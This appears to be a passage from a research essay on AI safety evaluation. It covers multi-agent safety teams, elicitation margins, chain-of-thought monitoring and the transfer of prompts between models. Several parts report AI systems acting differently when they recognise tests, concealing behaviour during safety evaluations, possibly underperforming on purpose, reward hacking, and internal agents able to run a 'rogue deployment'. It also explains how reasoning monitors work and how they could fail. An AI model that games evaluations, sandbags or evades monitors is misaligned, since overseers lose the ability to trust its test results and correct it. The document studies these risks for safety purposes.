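Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model later in 2025, comes closer to testing the cause. The newer model misbehaved far less in tests of this kind, but it often wrote that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved moderately more often in some cases. Recognizing the tests therefore explained part of the low rate, though apparently not most of it.

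The problem may have grown since then. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that three outside evaluators, including METR, found signs that GPT-5.6 reasons about safety tests and conceals its behavior during them. If it does, a low rate of unsafe behavior in tests with a safety instruction would be weak evidence that the instruction works in real use.

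### Teams of agents

An instruction that works on one agent may also fail when several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers. The agents' main task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety over cost.

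With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a more capable model didn't reliably make a safer team, and the gap on one task didn't predict the gap on the other.

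Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the prompt told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Teams did better when the manager either named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, or wrote safety requirements for the whole team before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated gain over the ordinary team on the sepsis task, averaged over the five models.

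| Change | Gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The two successful changes seem to work differently. Agents in ordinary teams mostly kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test all of it, notice that it missed patients, or fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 76% of the safety lead's gain but only 6% of the document's. The document apparently made each programmer more cautious without making anyone check the finished program.

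The evidence is weaker on the news task, where the lead and document together brought most models within a few points of the single agent. Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind, and the same three behaviors clearly explained the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above a single agent's.

The results from the five models are some evidence that the combination works across Claude versions. But the paper is only a few weeks old, and another group still needs to retest the result. Srinivasan and colleagues say the next step is to test models from other companies.

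## Safety evaluations that depend on how the model was prompted

Safety instructions aim to change what a model tends to do. Developers and governments also test what a model is able to do, such as whether it could break into a computer network. A weak prompt or scaffold in such a test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

If a model completes a dangerous task, evaluators know it has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool or stopped the run too soon. Even a standard few-shot prompt lowered Mathstral's score on grade-school mathematics by almost 10 points. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but a claim of safety needs an upper bound.

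### The margin for better elicitation

To estimate an upper bound, evaluators usually add a margin. They first make a reasonable effort at elicitation, using prompts, scaffolds or light training to get the model to show its full ability. They then allow for what a more determined team might achieve, and compare the total with the level at which the model would become dangerous:

measured score + margin < danger threshold

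If the total stays below the threshold, the developer treats the model as safe in this respect. An invented example shows how this argument can fail. Suppose experts set the threshold at 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and an older model scored 30% with a basic prompt and 40% with the best scaffold anyone had built for it. The evaluators use this 10-point gain as the margin for the next model.

| Model | Basic prompt | Projected maximum | Actual score with a good scaffold |
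|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30% | – | 40% |
| Newer | 45% | 55% | 70% |

Since 55% is below the threshold, the developer releases the newer model. Months later, someone builds a scaffold that adds 25 points, and the model completes 70% of the tasks. The evaluators measured both basic scores correctly, but they assumed the newer model would gain as little from a scaffold as the older one had.

That assumption would have been cautious for requests to think step by step, because later models generally gained less from them. But filler text helped only later models, and on ARC-AGI-3 a setup that preserved context helped GPT-6 Astra more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators therefore can't safely reuse an older model's margin without testing the new model.

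### How large the margin might be

METR (2024) tried to measure the effect of better elicitation by testing several versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. In a simple scaffold, the base model succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded about 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and a program that generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a separately trained model rated highest. This raised the success rate to 38%.

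METR saw this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily add much to a model that its developer has already trained well as an agent. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score had an error bar of 6 points, so the true gain could be as high as about 16 points if the errors were independent. A cautious evaluator would use a margin large enough to cover that. METR also had only limited access to the model for further training, and expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

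Points on different tests aren't comparable, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into training compute. If a technique lifts a model to the score of a similar model trained with five times as much compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. In one of their cases, better feedback for a program that checks solutions added 8 points on a mathematics test. Training a model with about 200 times as much compute had added 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain is:

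200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Step-by-step prompting had a gain above 9 on many tests. Techniques that required extra training typically used less than 1% of the model's original training compute, which means many more people could afford to improve a model than to build one.

The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took them from published papers and ran no experiments. They estimated 1.2 million for extra training data combined with voting on MATH, which they consider a sign that the logarithmic assumption had failed. They also think their figure for step-by-step prompting is too high, because the larger model in that comparison was undertrained for its size. They did not apply any gain to larger models, but noted that larger models often benefit more.

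The clearest evidence of a growing margin comes from token budgets, which limit how many tokens an agent may use before evaluators stop it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in March 2026 that larger budgets had rarely helped earlier models on hacking tasks, because many of those models got stuck early. Since November 2025, however, AISI reported that new models had productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

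AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later that year, measures the change. It uses time horizons like METR's, but with an 80% success rate and narrow hacking tasks. Current frontier models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who had doubled the 2-hour figure as a safety margin would have put the limit at 4 hours.

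Models released over the past year also seemed to improve faster at the larger budget. The trend was about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Long tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work.

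### What frameworks ask of evaluators

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators should match the effort of realistic misusers and give the model the kind of tools and scaffold it would have in use. The code also requires a safety margin, without specifying its size, to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the ability.

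In 2023, Anthropic set a numerical margin by building it into the threshold instead of adding it to the score. According to Davidson and colleagues, it counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered the warning level reached once the model passed half of the tasks.

METR (2024) also published example guidelines with more practical detail. The guidelines sort failures by whether someone could easily fix them. If the scaffold accidentally cut off part of the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds, the evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, and efforts to fix this kind of error on practice tasks didn't work, they count the attempt as a failure.

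Evaluators following these guidelines use whichever scaffold performs best, because an attacker seeking to use a dangerous ability would also look for the best result. They develop their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another, so that luck doesn't inflate the score.

Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what the model eventually does. It also suggests practising on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password, to test whether the elicitation methods can recover that ability. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

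AISI published its own protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. It now tests frontier models with several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more tokens still allow a model to complete harder tasks.

Even a careful evaluator may underestimate what a model can do. Evaluators often draw out an ability by training the model on human demonstrations, for instance, but the model might do better with strategies that no human would use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives this example and concludes that how well elicitation works is "a messy empirical question". In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, described the science of capability evaluation as underdeveloped.

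### Why measurement is getting harder

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Few tests contain enough tasks of that length to measure such horizons precisely. Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. A safety argument would have to assume a time horizon close to the top of that range.

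Longer tests are expensive to make because evaluators have to time skilled people on the same tasks. If two people attempt each of 50 new tasks and each attempt takes 32 hours, the timing alone takes 3,200 hours. Running models on longer tests also costs more. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI, and faster model releases leave less time to run them.

METR has also added tasks that a program can't grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is hard to turn into an upper bound, because experts would have to grade a new batch of attempts for every scaffold they tried to find out whether it helped.

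A model could also fail on purpose, and its score would then be no basis for a margin. In November 2026, a study in METR's *Notes* examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait.

To judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, METR used another AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped persuade METR that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model also made METR more confident in its measurements.

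### Claims that rest on visible reasoning

The GPT-5 review depended on reasoning that METR could read, and some broader safety arguments do too. If a model has to write out its steps to complete a hard task, a person or program reading them may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Korbak and colleagues support this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argue that current models need written reasoning as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and often reason openly even when they don't need to.

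Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning fragile. Further training could make the reasoning harder to understand or less representative of what the model is doing, particularly if developers reward reasoning for how it looks. Future models might also do more of their reasoning internally, without producing text. They therefore want developers to measure how well monitoring works on each model and consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

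How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut its reasoning short at different points, or inserted a mistake, and recorded whether the answer changed. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA's algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model answered 82 to 96% of those science questions correctly without reasoning.

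After reasoning, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tests. On addition problems, larger models depended less on written steps, and models of every size depended on them more when the problems were harder. A monitor that reads these steps may therefore work well on one model and poorly on a more capable successor that can do the same task without writing them.

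*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) criticizes the measure used to compare model sizes. On other model families, the measure followed accuracy so closely that it may be too simple to capture whether reasoning is faithful. For example, a model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer 75% of the time and appear to rely heavily on its reasoning.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes a model's reasoning only has to let a monitor detect the behavior in question, such as reward hacking, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model at a high effort setting could perform as well as a larger one at a low setting and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. Monitoring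 results therefore need to be reported with the effort setting, just as accuracy results do.

Researchers who extended Greenblatt's experiments to 43 benchmarks estimate that, without written reasoning, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 can correctly answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's 27-hour horizon, for agents that can reason in writing and use tools, is about 540 times as long. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that long, complicated projects still require written reasoning. METR's horizons are also doubling much faster, about every 3.6 months, so the gap is probably growing.

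The argument covers only harm that takes many steps to plan. A single bad decision may need no written reasoning, as with the models that favored Black job candidates without mentioning race. The claim that a model can't do multi-step planning without writing is also a claim about the limit of an ability, so it too needs a margin for better elicitation, such as the use of filler text.

### What a safety claim should state

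METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how to limit a claim to a particular time. It assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

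A claim about a single model should name the exact version, prompt, scaffold and date, because a change in any of them can change the result. It should also give the token budget and effort setting, and say whether the score was still rising when the test ended. For the newer model in the invented example, an adequate claim might read: "The 3 November version scored 45% with the attached prompt and scaffold, at high effort and 50 million tokens per task. The score had stopped rising. A second team spent four weeks on better scaffolds and gained 6 points on fresh tasks."

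That leaves a margin of 9 points below the 60% threshold, and the developer should state in the claim what would trigger a new test. Triggers include a new version of the model and a published scaffold that gains more than 9 points on a similar test. If the claim relies on monitoring, a change in training that affects the model's reasoning is also a trigger. A fall in prices can be one even when the model and scaffold stay the same, because attackers may then be able to afford a larger token budget than the evaluators used.

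## Choosing and designing research that outlasts one model

Research on prompts can go out of date as quickly as the safety claims that depend on those prompts. A researcher may spend six months on a technique and publish it just as a new model makes it unnecessary. Researchers have to use research taste, their judgment of which questions deserve the work, before they have results. Interconnects' *crafting a good reasoning model* describes a similar judgment inside AI companies, where building a good model requires turning down complex methods that raise test scores but make the model worse to use.

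A short-lived gain can still be worth having. If a company asks a model 100,000 questions a month, a prompt that adds 5 percentage points of accuracy for six months produces 30,000 more correct answers, which could easily justify a week's work. A research result should also remain useful after people stop using the model, and people disagree about how often prompting results do.

### The argument against building in structure

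In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing gets much cheaper in only slightly more time than a typical project takes. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The two approaches are compatible in principle, but they compete for researchers' time.

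Hyung Won Chung, who worked on instruction tuning at Google, made a version of this argument in a lecture on the design of language models. He treats built-in structure as a shortcut. A method with more structure does better when computing power is scarce but levels off as it grows, and a freer method that started out worse overtakes it. Chung wants researchers to add the structure they need now and remove it later, since the freest possible method may not work at all on today's computers. He thinks they rarely remove it, because they can publish a paper about adding a clever component but not about taking one out.

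Some results on prompts and scaffolds fit this account well. Human-written examples helped PaLM but held Mathstral back, and newer coding agents do well without SWE-agent's special commands.

### Chain of thought as a test case

The opposing view is that a prompting result can reveal an ability the model already has, and so suggest what to train next. Chain of thought is the best example, because developers now train models to do the reasoning that the prompt "Let's think step by step" elicited. Chowdhery (2025) still used the original finding to introduce that training in *RL for Autonomous Coding*, a talk on reinforcement learning that began with a tennis-ball problem. A model gets the problem wrong when asked for only the answer, and right when the prompt includes worked reasoning.

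Reasoning models may not have depended on the earlier prompting research, since reinforcement learning could have strengthened the habit without it. The 2022 papers may only have given developers a reason to try this training sooner.

Chain of thought is also a weaker counterexample to Sutton's argument than it first appears. The phrase that prompts it contains no knowledge of arithmetic, and it lets the model use more computation on a problem, which is the kind of method Sutton favors. A panel of five simulated doctors, by contrast, builds in somebody's idea of how to reach a diagnosis. So someone who accepts Sutton's argument could still have good reason to study chain of thought.

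The finding was useful partly because Wei and colleagues also tested why it worked, which gave developers some idea of what to train for. An emotional appeal that added two points would have given them much less guidance, even if the gain had been real. When choosing a project, a researcher can ask how useful the result would be if the prompt stopped working.

### Prompting skill and fixed prompts

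People can also change their prompts when the model changes. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025; published in *Information Systems Research* in 2026), Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much this matters through two experiments with OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In the first, participants tried to reproduce a given picture. In the second, they designed a logo for an invented organization, such as a family brewery in Vermont.

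The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a model without saying which one. Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice their basic pay. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge.

The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Any improvement over the original DALL-E 2 images came from the better model. The remaining difference between these new images and those made by DALL-E 3's own users came from how those users had adapted their prompts.

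| | Reproducing a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Prompts analyzed | 18,560 | 18,425 |
| Share of gain from the better model | 51% | 92.7% |
| Share of gain from adapted prompts | 48% | 7.2% (not significant) |
| Effect of secret rewriting on the gain | −58% | +3% (not significant) |

Given the 48% estimate's p-value of 0.024, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 90%, even if the estimate of the total gain is exactly right. The total gain was also modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in similarity to the target picture.

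DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts about a quarter longer in both experiments, but the extra detail clearly helped only when users had a specific picture to match. The model also had to be able to follow the detail, since the same prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. Filler text similarly helped only some later models. GPT-4's rewriting of prompts probably did harm in the first experiment because it added details that weren't in the target picture.

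On the picture task, someone who kept using their DALL-E 2 prompts would have missed roughly half of the benefit of the upgrade. Ordinary participants got that half within 30 minutes by trying a prompt, looking at the image and revising. That skill carries over to a new model better than any particular prompt does. But the experiments cover only one upgrade between two image generators, so the proportions may be quite different for language models.

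### Whether optimized prompts transfer

Programs can do this revising too. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a few training examples. A language model then reads the record of the run, including any error messages, and proposes new instructions. If these score higher on the same examples, GEPA tests them on a larger set. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

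Prompts that GEPA developed on the small open model Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average over six tests from 53.0% to 62.0%. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself reached 65.2%, so the Qwen prompts kept about three-quarters of the gain. Half of the gain from the Qwen prompts came from HotpotQA, where the system searches for documents twice. The instructions that GEPA wrote for GPT-4.1 Mini explain that the first search has already used the original question and that the second should look for what is missing. If the Qwen prompt contained similar information about the system, that would explain why it helped another model. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also found that instructions about the meaning of a task transferred reliably, while instructions about output format needed adapting.

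Other studies found less reliable transfer. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) moved prompts between models solving chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had gained the most from optimization, but its prompt lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found an average loss of 1.4% when a prompt was moved to another model.

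Two studies come closer to testing an upgrade within one model family. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B answered questions about images using prompts developed on three older models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It scored between 71.5% and 73.1%, compared with 75.0% using its own optimized prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) moved "soft prompts", which are learned numbers instead of words, from Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen3.5-9B. With these prompts, the newer model scored an average of 2.9 points above its baseline on 13 of 20 datasets and 3.1 points below it on the other seven. The overall average gain of 0.8 points obscures both the gains and the losses.

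Studies of transfer also use different comparisons. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 scored 92.3% on HumanEval with GPT-4o's best prompt and 98.4% with its own. GPT-4o's best prompt was therefore not the best one for o3, but without o3's score on a plain request, we can't tell whether that prompt helped or hurt.

Companies face the same problem. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1. The developers had adjusted the prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so almost any other model would probably have failed some. OpenAI warned in its guide that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally and infers fewer unstated rules. The developers spelled out those rules, and the new prompts passed every test.

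Some newer models may show little gain to transfer. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found no significant gain from four kinds of optimizer on Qwen3.8-Flash. They report that GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial task by 14 points, although the two scores they print differ by almost 19. They attribute about a quarter of the 14 points to scoring rules that GEPA inferred from its failures, which wouldn't help with real financial work. Their tests on such tasks normally used only 20 examples.

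### A more informative test

A researcher with a new technique should test it on at least two generations of models from each of several families. The models compared within a family should be similar in size where possible, unlike the Mistral pair in the Rostock study. Some of the models should have downloadable weights, so that others can still run them later. OpenAI gave users a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months for GPT-4.5-preview.

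The baseline prompt should ask a clear question and specify the output format. It should run at a stated effort setting and use as much compute as the technique. Researchers should compare the answers question by question and report every wording they tried. They should run the baseline and the technique on the same day, because in Yang and Li's tests the score for an unchanged prompt varied by about 0.7 points within a day and 2.8 between days. They should also record which model produced each reply, because some services sent requests to a different model during outages without saying so.

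A study should use a task on which models make errors that a prompt could fix. Yang and Li distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge, truncated output, and misunderstood instructions or formats, and they found that prompts helped only with the last kind. Researchers should also be able to renew the task as models improve. Lesort and colleagues can do this by making harder chess puzzles from new games, and their whole study cost about $800.

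Finally, the researcher should publish a prediction for the next model before it comes out, based on an explanation of why the technique works.

Suppose someone invents a "date table" prompt for scheduling questions, which tells the model to copy every deadline from a set of emails into a table before answering. A program generates 1,000 new problems. An older model from family A scores 45% with the plain question and 60% with the best of five wordings, so an ordinary paper might report a gain of 15 points.

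Giving the plain question the same number of tokens raises its score to 50%. Assigning one of the five wordings to each problem at random, instead of using the best one, lowers the technique's score to 58%, so the gain is now 8 points. The table shows invented results for all six models, with 95% margins of error.

| Model | Plain question, equal cost | Date table | Answers fixed / spoiled | Gain |
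|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, older | 50.0% | 58.0% | 130 / 50 | 8.0 ± 2.6 |
| A, newer | 64.0% | 70.0% | 100 / 40 | 6.0 ± 2.3 |
| B, older | 46.0% | 53.0% | 120 / 50 | 7.0 ± 2.5 |
| B, newer | 61.0% | 66.0% | 95 / 45 | 5.0 ± 2.3 |
| C, older | 55.0% | 61.0% | 110 / 50 | 6.0 ± 2.5 |
| C, newer | 70.0% | 70.5% | 55 / 50 | 0.5 ± 2.0 |

In families A and B, the gain fell by 2 points, which could be chance, and stayed almost the same as a share of headroom. In family C, it fell by 5.5 points, which is too much to be chance if the errors are independent. The newer C model still gets 30% of the problems wrong, so a lack of headroom doesn't explain the fall. Apparently, this model has learned to use the technique without being prompted. The researcher reads the replies to the plain question and finds that it makes its own date table 80% of the time, while the newer A and B models do so less than 10%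 of the time.

The researcher now publishes a prediction for the next model in family A. If that model makes date tables unprompted in most replies, the gain from the prompt will be below 2 points. Otherwise, the prompt will remove about a sixth of the remaining errors. For example, if the new model scores 76% on the plain question and rarely makes a table, the predicted gain is 4 points, and a result near zero would count against the explanation. If the model does make its own tables and the gain disappears, users no longer need the prompt, but the result supports the explanation, and the developer of family B can try training its models to make date tables.
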